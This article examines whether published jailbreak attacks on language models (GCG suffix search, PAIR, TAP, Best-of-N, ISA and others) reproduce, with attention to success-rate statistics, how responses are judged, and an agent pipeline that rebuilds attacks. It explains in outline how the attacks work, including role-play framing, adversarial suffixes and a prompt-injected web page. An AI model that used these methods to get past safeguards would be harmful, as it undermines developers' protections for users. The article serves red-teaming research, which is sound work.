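# Do published attacks on language models reproduce, and how far do they generalise?

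## What a published attack claims, and what counts as reproducing it

Developers train large language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. Researchers look for inputs that get round these refusals, partly to measure how well the training holds. An attack is an input, or a method for producing inputs, meant to make a language model do something its developer trained or instructed it not to do. A paper that presents a new attack nearly always reports an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests on which the attack worked. Other researchers use the ASR to rank attacks, compare models and test defences, and some rerun the attack.

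Papers often report different success rates for the same attack on the same model. The best-known automated attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches for a string of text that makes a model comply. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG and reported a rate of 88% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta. Later papers that ran GCG on this model as a baseline for their own attacks reported lower rates: 68% in *COLD-Attack* (2024), 43% in *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), 33% in a separate paper also called *AutoDAN* (Zhu and colleagues, 2023), and 23.7% in *AdvPrompter* (2024). *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) lists these five figures together. All five papers used the same public weights, but they differed in their requests, search settings and ways of judging a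 response. The problem extends beyond GCG. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tested many published attacks and could not reproduce some of the reported rates.

### Jailbreaks, suffixes and injections

Suppose a bakery runs a chat assistant and instructs it never to reveal the secret ingredient in its lemon cake.

A jailbreak is an attack in which the user gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. If an assistant refuses to reveal an ingredient in a recipe, a customer might ask for a scene from a play in which a baker recites the recipe, and the assistant writes the ingredient into the dialogue. An adversarial suffix serves the same purpose. The customer asks for the ingredient outright and adds a string of, say, twenty unrelated word fragments and punctuation marks. The string usually means nothing to people, but a search program selected it because it makes the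 model more likely to answer.

In a prompt injection, someone other than the user puts the attack in material that the model reads while working for the user. For example, a baker asks an assistant to summarise a supplier's web page. The page contains an instruction for AI readers to recommend the supplier's flour, and the summary ends with a recommendation that the baker didn't ask for.

### Four families of attack

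Attacks differ in how they arrive at their inputs, and this decides what a second team has to repeat.

A fixed template is a piece of text with a slot for the request. People wrote the early ones by hand and shared them online. Using a template involves no search, so the same template and request always make the same input. A template can work well on one model and hardly at all on another. Liu and colleagues found that one popular hand-written template had a success rate of about 34% on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and 2 to 3% on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

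Gradient-guided suffix search, the family of attacks that includes GCG, needs access to the model's weights. The program starts with a filler string after the request. At each step, it uses the model's gradients to shortlist swaps of single tokens (words or fragments of words) that should make the model more likely to open its reply with a sentence agreeing to the request. It then tries a random batch of those swaps and keeps the best one. Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps. Searching for a separate suffix for each request gave a 56% success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat, while searching for a single "universal" suffix over 25 requests at once gave the 88%.

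A third family of attacks uses one model to rewrite prompts against another. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), an attacker model writes a prompt, the target model responds, and the attacker revises the prompt using a score for the response. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) ran this process in 30 separate streams for each request, with at most three rounds per stream. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) generates several rewrites at each round and drops the weak ones. Neither method needs the target's weights, but a re-run has to match the attacker model as well as the target.

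Repeated sampling is the simplest automated method. Best-of-N makes N randomly altered copies of a request and counts a success if any of them gets a harmful response. Its success rate is therefore a best-of-K rate, with K equal to N. Such a rate is easier to raise than a one-shot rate, where each request gets a single response.

Every attack except the fixed template involves chance. A new random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, gives new candidates and possibly a new result, so Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, treat the success rate as a random variable rather than a fixed property of an attack. Most attacks also have settings to choose, such as the number of rounds or the wording of a system prompt, so a published rate is a claim about the particular settings used. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success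 Rate Is Not Enough*, object that researchers report rates for only a few of the possible settings, and that later researchers then compare their own results with the rate for just one.

### The requests

A request here means the underlying harmful goal, before any attack is applied. Most requests come from three public sets. Zou and colleagues built AdvBench to test GCG. They describe it as 500 harmful instructions, on themes from profanity to cybercrime, but most papers that use it count 520. Mazeika and colleagues released HarmBench in 2024, and its standard part has 200 requests. JailbreakBench has 100 requests in ten categories. Of these, 18 come from AdvBench, 27 come from HarmBench and the competition that preceded it, and 55 are new. Chao and colleagues assembled it partly because many older sets contained duplicates and requests that no model could fulfil.

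GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B varies widely between benchmarks. *REPRO* (2026) reprints the HarmBench figures, which are 34.5% for GCG, 7.5% for PAIR, 5.5% for TAP and 0.1% for human-written jailbreaks. On JailbreakBench, GCG's rate is only 3%, a drop that Chao and colleagues attribute mainly to harder requests and a more conservative judge. Success also seems to depend on where the requests within JailbreakBench came from. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that PAIR succeeded against Vicuna on 58% of the new requests and 83% of those from AdvBench, although the AdvBench figure is based on only 18 requests.

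### Three ways to check a result

"We could not reproduce it" can describe quite different events.

The most literal check is to send the exact inputs from an earlier study again. JailbreakBench archives its attack prompts so that others can do this. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt attacks and defences, an exact replay is possible on a model that runs on the researcher's own machine if the seeds, decoding settings, hardware and software all stay the same. On a model that a company hosts, researchers can at best report a dated measurement.

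When a replay fails on identical local weights, the first success probably depended on a lucky sample, an unrecorded setting or a lenient judge. When it fails on a hosted model, the company may have changed the model. After Chao and colleagues released their prompts, they saw GCG's success rate on OpenAI's GPT models fall to about 5%, which they suspect was due to safety patches. Neither kind of failure means that the method has failed, because a new search might find inputs that work.

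Replayed attacks often succeed only some of the time. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) examined 152 cases in which a slightly altered everyday instruction had led Claude 4.5 Haiku, acting as an agent that operates a computer, to do something harmful. The researchers ran each instruction five more times. The harm recurred at least once in 87.5% of cases, but in only 57.6% of individual runs. Some drop from 100% was to be expected even with nothing changed, because they replayed only cases that had already succeeded once.

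Re-implementing an attack means writing new code for it from its paper, with or without the original code. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, re-implemented 30 attacks with AI coding agents. They used matched settings, keeping each paper's requests, target model, attack parameters and judge as far as they could. PAIR had a success rate of 64%, compared with a reported 62%, and TAP had 86%, compared with a reported 94%. A re-implementation that falls well short of the reported rate is hard to interpret, because the paper may omit an important detail or the new code may contain a mistake, and the success rate alone doesn't show which. A match is more informative, because it shows that the description (plus the code, if the team used it) was enough to get the result.

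A fresh search runs the attack's search procedure again to find new inputs. If the success rate falls sharply, the first run was lucky or the search depends heavily on its settings, though the old inputs may still work. The rate can also rise. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) re-ran GCG on 50 samples against models trained to resist prompt injection. For a Mistral-7B model with a defence called StruQ, the new search reached a success rate of 88%, compared with 15% in the original paper. The original code had searched for suffixes under one prompt format and tested them under another, which probably made the attack look weaker, and the defence stronger, than they were.

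### Reproduction and generalisation

Replay, re-implementation and fresh search all test a claim as the paper stated it. An attack generalises if it also works on other requests, models or tasks, or at a later date, and even one that reproduces perfectly can generalise badly. Researchers say an attack transfers when it works on a request, model or task it was not made for.

The original GCG paper contains both sorts of result. The 88% is the universal suffix's success rate on the 25 requests used in the search. The same suffix had a success rate of 84% on 100 requests not used in the search, which is evidence of generalisation to new requests of the same kind. The 3% from JailbreakBench does not refute the 88%, because Chao and colleagues tested the same model with different requests, a separate suffix for each request and a different judge.

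If a company updates a hosted model but keeps its name, anyone who then replays an attack on it is testing a later model, whether they intend to or not.

### The success rate and its sampling error

For a test set of n requests, the rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i, P_i)$$

where P_i is a request, R_i is the target model's response to the attacked version of it, and J is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The target model includes its system prompt and sampling settings as well as its weights. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another model, and the choice is not a formality: in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), changing the evaluation procedure moved the same attack from the top of a ranking to the bottom.

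The name "attack success rate" is a little misleading. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that it is the share of requests on which the attack succeeded, not the share of attempts. Ten tries at one request add at most one to the count of successes. They also distinguish the rate from the probability it estimates, which is the probability that the attack succeeds, under stated conditions, on a request drawn from some wider population. Two papers can report different estimates of the same probability because each tested a limited number of requests.

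If the true probability is p and the requests are independent, the standard error of the rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. With 50 requests and a rate of 50%, that is plus or minus 14 points. The difference between two independent runs has a standard error larger by a factor of √2, so its interval is plus or minus 20 points. A team that gets 40% where the original paper got 55% on 50 requests has not shown a discrepancy.

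| Requests | Margin for one run at 50% | Margin for the difference between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points | ±44 points |
| 50 | ±14 | ±20 |
| 100 (JailbreakBench) | ±10 | ±14 |
| 200 (HarmBench, standard) | ±7 | ±10 |
| 520 (AdvBench) | ±4 | ±6 |

Near 0% or 100% this simple formula breaks down. An attack that fails on all 50 requests would get an interval of zero width, as if its failure on every other request were certain. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) uses the Wilson score interval for this reason:

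$$\frac{1}{1+z^2/n}\left(\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right)$$

with the observed rate as p̂ and z = 1.96. For 0 successes in 50 it runs from 0 to about 7%. For the 3 in 100 that GCG managed on JailbreakBench, it runs from about 1% to 8%.

Reusing the same requests in both runs can narrow the interval for the difference, because a request that is hard in one run tends to be hard in the other. If two runs each succeed on 50% of the same 50 requests, and the outcome changes on ten of them, five in each direction, the margin for the difference is about 12 points, compared with 20 without pairing. Pairing doesn't narrow the interval if the outcomes in the two runs are unrelated. McNemar's test is suitable for paired results and uses only the requests where the outcomes differ. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) uses it to compare GCG with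 another attack.

The formula accounts only for chance in which requests the researchers tested. A universal suffix also comes from a single run of a random search, and every request is tested with that same suffix, so the formula understates the uncertainty. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports similar results from two runs of one Best-of-N condition on 100 requests, with 61 and 59 successes. But the paper's resampling intervals for such rates are biased downwards, because resampling the recorded responses can lose a rare success but can never add one to a request that had none. In a simulation with a true rate of 63.4%, the nominal 95% interval contained that rate in only 4% of datasets. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that an interval allows for sampling variation but not for systematic error, such as a judge that counts too many responses as successes, which more data of the same kind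 would not correct.

We can apply this test to the GCG figures. The 33% in the *AutoDAN* paper by Zhu and colleagues has a spread of 57.7 points, exactly the standard deviation of one success and two failures, so it may rest on only three results and be almost uninformative. *COLD-Attack* used 50 requests for its 68%, and Liu and colleagues used 520 for their 43%. If we treat these as independent runs, the difference is 25 points, with a margin of error of about 14. The 23.7% in *AdvPrompter* comes from a training split of roughly 312 requests and is 19 points below the 43%, with a margin of error of about 6. Chance variation in which requests were sampled is too small to explain gaps of that size.

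## Rebuilding attacks from papers and code

The teams behind the five GCG figures each ran the attack in their own way. A stricter test is to rebuild published attacks and run each one under the conditions its paper describes. Fang and colleagues did this for 30 jailbreaks in Jailbreak Foundry, the project behind the PAIR and TAP figures above. The rebuilt attacks' success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points higher than the original papers reported.

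That average is a poor guide to individual attacks. About 18 of the 30 came within 5 points of the reported rate, and six missed it by more than 10. The average also depends on which attacks the team included and on a repair step that could only raise it.

### From paper to running code

The original code for an attack is often unavailable or no longer works. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, looked for code from 382 papers on jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination, and found an accessible repository for only 44%. They also tried to run 31 benchmarks on the same topics, allowing four hours for set-up and debugging. Only 39% ran without changes, which matches 12 of 31 and so seems to count the four benchmarks with no public code as failures. Code that uses OpenAI's Python library without specifying a version, for example, can stop working when the library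 is updated. Different teams may then repair the code differently and get different results.

Jailbreak Foundry rewrites every attack for one shared library, which sends messages to models, retries failed calls and records results. *Paper2Skill* (2026), which describes a similar, later project, points out that much of the work remains even with a shared library, because someone still has to understand each paper and fit its method to the library. In Jailbreak Foundry, three AI agents do this work.

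The planner, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, reads the whole paper and the authors' code, if any. It writes a plan that lists the attack's steps, exact prompts, parameters and their defaults, and controls such as the number of restarts. The coder, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, turns the plan into a program and tries it on at least one request, fixing errors until it runs. The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex, then compares the program with the plan line by line. It accepts the program only if nothing required is missing and nothing alters the attack's behaviour.

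If the auditor finds a fault, it writes a report, the coder revises the program, and the auditor checks it again. Attacks typically took around two or five rounds. The loop ends when the auditor accepts the program or after a fixed number of rounds, so a program can reach the final test without passing the audit.

The audit also can't catch a planner's misreading of the paper. The auditor never runs the program, and both it and the coder are instructed to follow the plan and not read the paper, so the auditor will approve code that repeats the planner's mistake. A poor plan can do more damage than having no plan. When Fang and colleagues switched the planner to another model, Kimi K2.5, the success rate of a complex multi-turn attack called GTA fell from 100% to 46%. With no planner, it was 94%.

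Next comes the test in matched settings. Fang and colleagues took one result from each paper, choosing the most recent GPT model in its main results table. They then ran the rebuilt attack in the settings of that result and measured the gap

$$\Delta = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{rebuilt}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{reported}}$$

so a positive gap means that the rebuilt attack succeeded more often than the original.

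Building an attack took 28 minutes on average, with a range of 3 to 96 minutes. This includes planning, coding, auditing and small trial runs, but not the full test. In a sample of 12 attacks, the agents used about 3.9 million tokens per attack, most of them cached text that the models had already processed. Using agents can save a researcher who wants to try a new attack a lot of time, regardless of the average gap.

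If a call to a model still fails after several retries, Jailbreak Foundry leaves that request out of the success rate. Suppose an attack succeeds on 30 of 50 requests and calls fail on another five. Jailbreak Foundry would report 30 out of 45, or 67%, while a paper that counted failed calls as unsuccessful attacks would report 60%. Fang and colleagues intended this rule to stop broken runs from inflating the rate, but the rule can also raise the rate, particularly if calls fail more often on the requests that models are most likely to refuse.

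### What the average hides

The results for individual attacks vary widely around the average. The table shows five of these attacks. Among them, ReNeLLM rewords a request and places it in a new scenario, SATA-ELP masks key words in the request, and ISA (Intent Shift Attack) rewords a request so that it looks like a general enquiry.

| Attack | Reported rate | Rebuilt rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
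| PAIR | 62% | 64% | +2 |
| TAP | 94% | 86% | −8 |
| ReNeLLM | 58.9% | 72.4% | +13.5 |
| SATA-ELP | 48% | 64.4% | +16.4 |
| ISA | 72% | 56% | −16 |

The rebuilt ISA attack scored 16 points below its reported rate, and the rebuilt SATA-ELP attack scored 16.4 points above its own. These large gaps nearly cancel, averaging +0.2 points, which is almost the same as the headline figure.

Across all 30 attacks, the gaps between reproduced and reported rates range from −16 points for ISA to +20 for SATA-MLM, a variant of SATA-ELP. Six attacks differ from their reported rates by more than 10 points. Four of these are higher, and two are lower, ISA and SCP (−11.8). The paper counts 16 attacks above their reported rates, but two of these are exact matches, so 14 are above, 14 are below and two are equal. Fang and colleagues' software page describes the 16 more accurately as at or above zero.

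The mean absolute gap is a better summary, because it ignores the sign of each gap and so doesn't let opposite errors cancel:

$$\frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{30}|\Delta_i|$$

The paper gives this as 5.7 points, but for three attacks (QueryAttack, RTS-Attack and TrojFill) the printed gap does not equal the difference between the two printed rates. Recalculating from the rates gives about 5.9. Either figure is more than twenty times the 0.26-point average in the paper's abstract.

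The 5.9-point difference and the six misses out of 30 are roughly what one would expect if every attack reproduced perfectly and every test used only 50 requests, as many jailbreak papers do. With a true success rate of 80%, two independent runs of that size would differ by about 6 points on average through chance alone, and about a fifth of such pairs would differ by more than 10 points. But some tests were larger, and reusing the same requests should reduce the effect of chance, so real differences probably account for part of the spread. Running each attack several times would help to separate real differences from chance.

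In a summary for general readers, Fang and colleagues describe the rebuilt attacks as "usually matching" the reported rates. About 60% of the attacks came within 5 points of those rates, so the description is fair if that counts as a match.

### Which attacks were included

Fang and colleagues drew these 30 attacks only from papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, and considered only text attacks that don't need the target model's gradients, so the 30 are not a random sample of published jailbreaks. GCG needs those gradients and was excluded, so the project can't show which of the conflicting GCG figures is right.

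The included attacks may also have been easier than most to rebuild. Fang and colleagues had official code for 22 of the 30 (73%) and worked from the paper alone for the other eight. Only 44% of the papers that Chu and colleagues examined had official code, although those papers are older and cover more than jailbreaks.

A more serious concern is that the team may have dropped attacks it couldn't rebuild. The paper explains which papers were eligible but doesn't report how many the team tried or how many rebuilds failed. It reports that 82% of runs finished within an hour, which is impossible with exactly 30 runs (24 would be 80% and 25 would be 83%) and suggests that there were more. The extra runs could be repeats of the same attacks, so this doesn't prove that any were dropped.

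The missing number matters because counting failed attempts would lower the share of attacks that reproduced. If the team had tried 40 attacks and given up on ten, 18 of the 40 would have come within 5 points, which is 45% instead of 60%. MLCommons, by comparison, disclosed that it could not reproduce some published rates. The Jailbreak Foundry software now includes a tool that finds new jailbreak papers, rebuilds their attacks and lists the ones that failed, so future reports could include this count.

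### A repair step that works in one direction

When a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short of its reported success rate, the pipeline tried to repair it. Another agent, Claude Code, compared the program with the plan and the paper's code, and noted possible reasons for the low rate. It then edited the program, and the pipeline reran the test. The repaired version replaced the earlier one if its success rate was at least as high.

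Fang and colleagues report this step for six attacks. Five improved, and the mean gap across all six shrank from −16.2 to −7.6 points. They conclude that faults in the new code, rather than missing information in the papers, caused most of the shortfall. The improvements were largest for complicated attacks with many unstated defaults, which supports that explanation.

But the pipeline never repaired an attack for succeeding too often. SATA-MLM, which overshot by 20 points, stayed as it was, while an attack that undershot by 20 would have had a second chance. The effect on the headline figure is easy to estimate. Six attacks gained an average of 8.6 points, which adds

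$$\frac{6 \times 8.6}{30} \approx 1.7$$

points to the mean over all 30. Without the repairs, the mean gap would have been about −1.5 instead of +0.26. The count of large misses would also look different. All six attacks had to be more than 10 points short to qualify for repair, and only two still were in the final results. Without that step, ten of the 30 would have missed by more than 10 points.

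Some of the improvement may also be luck. Even if a repair changes nothing, keeping the higher of two independent runs raises the expected rate by σ/√π, where σ is the standard deviation of a single run. With 50 requests, σ is at most 7 percentage points, so the increase is up to 4 points. Attacks that qualified for repair because of an unlucky first run would also tend to do better the second time, with or without a repair.

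A fairer procedure would investigate large gaps whether the rebuilt attack does better or worse than the published one. It would accept a repair because it brings the code closer to the original method, regardless of how the repair changes the success rate.

### Does the authors' code help?

To measure how much the original code contributes, Fang and colleagues had agents rebuild five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper and its code. The mean success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers.

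GTA, which has a lot of supporting code, gained the most at 48.6 points. SATA-MLM gained 34.8 points and SATA-ELP gained 10.1, while the two simplest attacks, ABJ and EquaCode, gained about 5 each. These gains average 20.8 points, one point more than the difference between the two means, so at least one of the printed figures must be wrong. According to Fang and colleagues, the code mostly supplied details that the papers left out, such as default values, exact prompt layout and when to retry.

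These results show that a paper's text is often not enough to recover an attack's full strength. The mean was 10.5 points below the reported figure without the code and 9.3 points above it with the code. Because the error was nearly as large in the other direction, the results don't show that the code made the rebuilt attacks more faithful.

A paper claims that a particular procedure succeeds at a particular rate, so a rebuilt attack that succeeds much more often fails to reproduce the result, just as one that succeeds much less often does. Either the procedure or the test has changed, the original figure was too low, or chance has played a part. For SATA-MLM, Fang and colleagues attribute the increase to stronger retries and a more consistent choice of which word to mask. The improved attack is useful to a developer who wants to know how vulnerable a model is, but its success rate doesn't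 confirm the one reported for the original.

Using a paper's code can raise an attack's success rate while moving it further from the published result. The SATA-ELP paper reported a success rate of 48%. The version built from the text alone reached 54.3%, and adding the code raised it to about 64%, which widened the gap with the paper from about 6 points to about 16.

The same confusion affects the tests of the agents themselves. Removing the planner lowered ReNeLLM's success rate from 72.4% to 58%, which Fang and colleagues count as a loss. But 58% is within one percentage point of the 58.9% reported in the original paper. This may well be a coincidence, since removing the planner could introduce errors that happen to offset an inflated success rate. We can't tell from the success rate alone which version is closer to the published attack.

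The choice of attacks limits what this experiment can show, because the five included some with the largest overshoots in the full set. This made a mean above the reported figure likely. The agents also read the original code but did not run it. Running it in the same test would have given a third figure for each attack and helped to show whether a gap came from the rebuilding or from the original result.

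### Checking the method as well as the rate

For a few attacks, Fang and colleagues compared more than success rates. One was Past Tense, which keeps rewording a request until one wording works. They ran the original and rebuilt versions on three requests. Both succeeded on the same two and failed on the third after 20 attempts. On one of the successes, the original needed one attempt and the rebuilt version needed three.

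They also manually compared four rebuilt attacks with the original code, using eight criteria such as the order of steps, the prompts and the stopping rule. Each criterion was worth two points.

| Attack | Score out of 16 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 16 | +0.4 |
| TrojFill | 15 | −6.3 as printed |
| ReNeLLM | 13 | +13.5 |
| ABJ | 12 | +4.9 |

All four passed, and the reviewers found only small differences. In ReNeLLM, for example, the rebuilt version uses a fixed temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is), while the original picks a new one for each call. Finding only small differences is better evidence that a rebuilt attack matches the original than a similar success rate, because two different methods can have the same rate by chance.

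A higher score also didn't always mean a smaller gap. TrojFill scored 15 but had a gap of about 6 points, while ABJ had the lowest score and a smaller gap. Four attacks are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that nearly identical code can give noticeably different results. Fang and colleagues suspect that TrojFill's gap comes from how the software runs the attack and communicates with the model.

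### How small settings can matter

ISA is the clearest case of a gap between reported and reproduced results that nobody could trace to the attack's main logic. *Friend or Foe* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) reported that ISA succeeded on 36 of 50 AdvBench requests (72%) against GPT-4.1. Jailbreak Foundry's version succeeded on 28 (56%). The repair agent found that the version's main logic already matched the original code, and ISA was the only one of six attacks that the repair did not improve.

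ISA is short, but small differences at several points could affect the result. GPT-4o first puts the request into a standard form and then rewords it in one of five ways. The target model answers the reworded request, and GPT-4o judges the answer. Fang and colleagues suspect that three details affect the result.

- **Message format.** Ding and colleagues left the system prompt empty. Some software adds a default one, and even a short instruction can change whether a model refuses.
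- **Response length.** The original study allowed up to 8,192 tokens. With a lower limit, the target might start to comply but run out of space, and the judge might count the incomplete answer as a failure.
- **Passing text between steps.** If the first rewrite includes a label or quotation marks that the software fails to remove, the second rewrite starts from different text. The target then receives a different request from the one in the original study.

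ISA's success rate also depends on the type of rewording. On those 50 requests, three of the five types reached 72% against GPT-4.1, while the other two reached 30% and 22%. The published figure is the rate for the best types, so a team that rebuilt ISA correctly but used one of the other two could fall short of it by more than 40 points.

Fang and colleagues did not test these explanations separately, so the cause of the 16-point gap remains unknown. Chance could account for some of it, since the margin of error for the difference would be about 19 points if the two runs were independent. The repair agent could edit the attack and its test script but not the shared library, so it couldn't have fixed a problem in how the library formats messages.

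Ding and colleagues had published the token limit, the temperature and the empty system prompt, along with the prompts for rewording. If one of those settings caused the gap, the information was available but was lost during rebuilding. Better reporting alone would not have prevented this. The second team would also have needed to compare the exact messages that each program sent to the model.

### What a match can establish

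When a rebuilt attack matches its reported success rate, the original result is less likely to be due to a coding error or a lucky run. But a rebuild in matched settings uses the same judge as the original study, so the match doesn't show that the judge identifies harmful responses correctly.

Suppose an attack really succeeds on 30% of requests. The judge recognises every real success but also accepts 40% of the failures. The measured rate is then

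$$0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.40 = 0.58$$

or 58%. A second team that uses the same judge will also get about 58%. The reproduction is excellent, and both figures are almost twice the true rate.

If the second team changes the judge, a matching success rate is still not conclusive evidence that the attack reproduced. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* warns that two judges can produce the same overall rate while disagreeing about individual responses. In a test with 50 responses, each judge could count 30 successes, with only ten responses counted by both. Someone has to compare the judges' verdicts on the same responses and check both sets against reliable human labels.

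A lenient judge may greatly inflate an attack's reported success rate. *GuidedBench* (2025) gives the judge a separate checklist for each request, listing the specific information a successful response should contain. Some of the attacks it tested had reported success rates above 90% on earlier benchmarks, but the best one reached only about 30% on GuidedBench. The benchmark itself is also new, so the stricter judging may not explain the whole drop. But a faithful rebuild of one of those attacks, with its original requests and judge, could reproduce the 90% exactly without revealing any inflation.

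## Running an automated search again

GCG is a partly random search, so even a perfect copy of its code wouldn't show which of its reported success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat is right. The result depends on the seed, how long the search runs and which suffix the researchers keep. Many of the reported rates measure different things, but a few seem to measure the same thing and still differ by more than 30 percentage points.

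### How GCG searches

GCG looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to open its reply with a target sentence agreeing to the request. It does this by lowering the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(y \mid r, s)$$

where r is the request, s is the suffix, y is the target sentence and p is the probability that the model starts its reply with y. The loss covers only the opening. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis found that Gemma-7B, an open model from Google, often began with something close to the target sentence and then refused anyway. Other attacks worked although the model never produced the sentence. A low loss is therefore only a rough guide to whether a suffix works.

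Zou and colleagues used suffixes of 20 tokens and shortlisted 256 replacements for each token, which gave 5,120 possible swaps at every step. The program tested a random 512 of these per step, or 256,000 candidates over a run of 500 steps. Two runs with different seeds test different swaps at the first step, so they usually continue from different suffixes. The gradients and shortlists then differ too, and the runs diverge further.

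The program moves to the best candidate in the batch even if that candidate is worse than the current suffix, so the loss can rise. The last suffix, the suffix with the lowest loss and the first suffix that gets a harmful response can be three different strings. The success rate depends on which of them the researchers count.

### What the rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat measure

Several other papers ran GCG on this model. *PAL* (2024) and *AttnGCG* (2024) used GCG as a baseline for improved versions of the attack. *AmpleGCG* (2024) studied the suffixes that GCG normally discards, and *What Counts as Attack Success?* used GCG's outputs to compare judges.

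| Rate | Source | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | Zou and colleagues | One shared suffix on the 25 requests used to find it, after 500 steps |
| 84% | Zou and colleagues | The same suffix on 100 other requests |
| 56% | Zou and colleagues | A separate suffix for each of 100 requests, after 500 steps |
| 56% | *PAL* | A separate suffix for each request, after 1,000 steps |
| 46% | *AttnGCG* | 1,000 steps, with the standard system prompt and a GPT model as judge |
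| 51% | *AttnGCG* | The same, with a keyword judge |
| 23% | *AmpleGCG* | One shared suffix on 30 requests not used to find it |
| 20% | *AmpleGCG* | The lowest-loss suffix for each of 30 requests |
| about 80% | *AmpleGCG* | Any suffix from the search for each of 30 requests |
| 4.2% | *What Counts as Attack Success?* | All 520 AdvBench requests, with a human judge |

The well-known 88% success rate comes from only 25 requests, so its Wilson interval runs from 70% to 96%. Zou and colleagues counted a response as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt at the request, and deciding this sometimes took human judgement. Their paper also reports an unrelated 88% success rate for making Vicuna-7B output exact strings.

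*PAL* calls it counter-intuitive that one shared suffix did better than separate ones. A suffix that works for every request could also serve as the separate suffix for each, so a perfect separate search would do at least as well. The 56% therefore probably reflects a weakness in the separate search, which missed suffixes that exist. One possible reason is that the shared search checks whether its suffix works on the requests so far before adding another, while the separate search only follows the loss. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis saw the same pattern on newer models and suspect that the separate search fits its suffix too closely to one request.

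The result depends even more on which suffixes are tested. GCG normally keeps the suffix with the lowest loss, and in *AmpleGCG* those suffixes worked on 20% of requests. When the researchers also tried the other candidates from the search, they found at least one working suffix for about 80% of requests. Part of the increase comes from having more attempts at each request. But the suffix with the lowest loss was not always the best one, and a team that saved only that suffix would have missed most of the working attacks.

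The choice of target sentence also affects the rate. In *PAL*, a target sentence that suited the format of Llama-2's replies raised GCG's rate from 56% to 76% with no other change. With further changes to the loss and the code, the rate reached 94% at 1,000 steps. A gradient-free version of this improved attack reached 78%.

Some papers use "attack success rate" for a different quantity. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) ran GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat for 500 to 3,000 steps. It defines the rate as the share of a target text that the model reproduces, averaged over 50 responses. A rate of 60% could mean that every response contained 60% of the text, so the paper's rates are not comparable with any in the table.

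Some disagreements remain after accounting for these differences. Zou and colleagues and *AmpleGCG* both searched for one suffix over 25 requests and tested it on other requests. Zou and colleagues reported a success rate of 84%, and *AmpleGCG* reported 23%. With a separate suffix for each request, the rates were 56% and 20%. The margin of error for each difference is about 17 points. *PAL* matched the original 56% exactly, but used twice as many steps. On Vicuna-7B, its rate was 86%, compared with 99% in the original.

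The 4.2% is the hardest result to reconcile with the others. Liu and colleagues reported 43% for the same model and the same number of AdvBench requests. A stricter judge can't explain most of that gap, because *What Counts as Attack Success?* also applied eight automatic judges to its responses, and none counted more than 7.7% as successes. The suffixes must have been much less effective, either because the search was weaker or the model received them under different conditions.

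The other baseline figures, 68%, 33% and 23.7%, are harder to compare. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis list them without the number of steps, the type of suffix or the judge used for each, and a difference in any of these could cause a large gap.

### How much the seed can explain

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis suggest that the published rates vary so much because GCG is random. This is plausible when all prompts share one suffix, but not when each prompt has its own.

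Suppose each of n requests gets its own search, and the search for request i succeeds with probability q_i. If the searches are independent, the standard deviation of the success rate between seeds is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(1-q_i)} \le \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

which is at most 5 points for 100 requests and about 2 points for 520. Lucky and unlucky searches largely cancel out. New seeds alone would hardly ever turn a rate of 56% into one of 20%.

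With a shared suffix, one search decides the result for every request, so differences between searches don't average out. If half of all searches found a suffix that works on 80% of requests and the other half found one that works on 20%, the reported rate would be near 80% or 20%, depending on the seed. Testing the suffix on more requests would not reduce this variation. The gap between 84% and 23% could therefore be luck, and only repeating the whole search would show whether it is.

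*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) ran GCG with ten seeds on HarmBench's 200 standard requests, using a separate suffix for each request. The 95% intervals for the mean success rate were at most ±3 points on every model. If those intervals reflect only differences between seeds, single runs had a standard deviation of about 4 points or less, which is close to the limit in the formula.

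Few teams repeat GCG this often because it takes so much computing time. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), which introduced PAIR, reports that GCG takes nearly two hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU. If each request takes that long, 100 requests need about 180 GPU-hours, and ten seeds need 1,800. Searching for a shared suffix, the kind of search that most needs repeating, takes less time. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis spent about 16 GPU-hours finding one for each of three models, compared with 64 hours on separate suffixes for 100 requests.

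### Stopping rules and computing budgets

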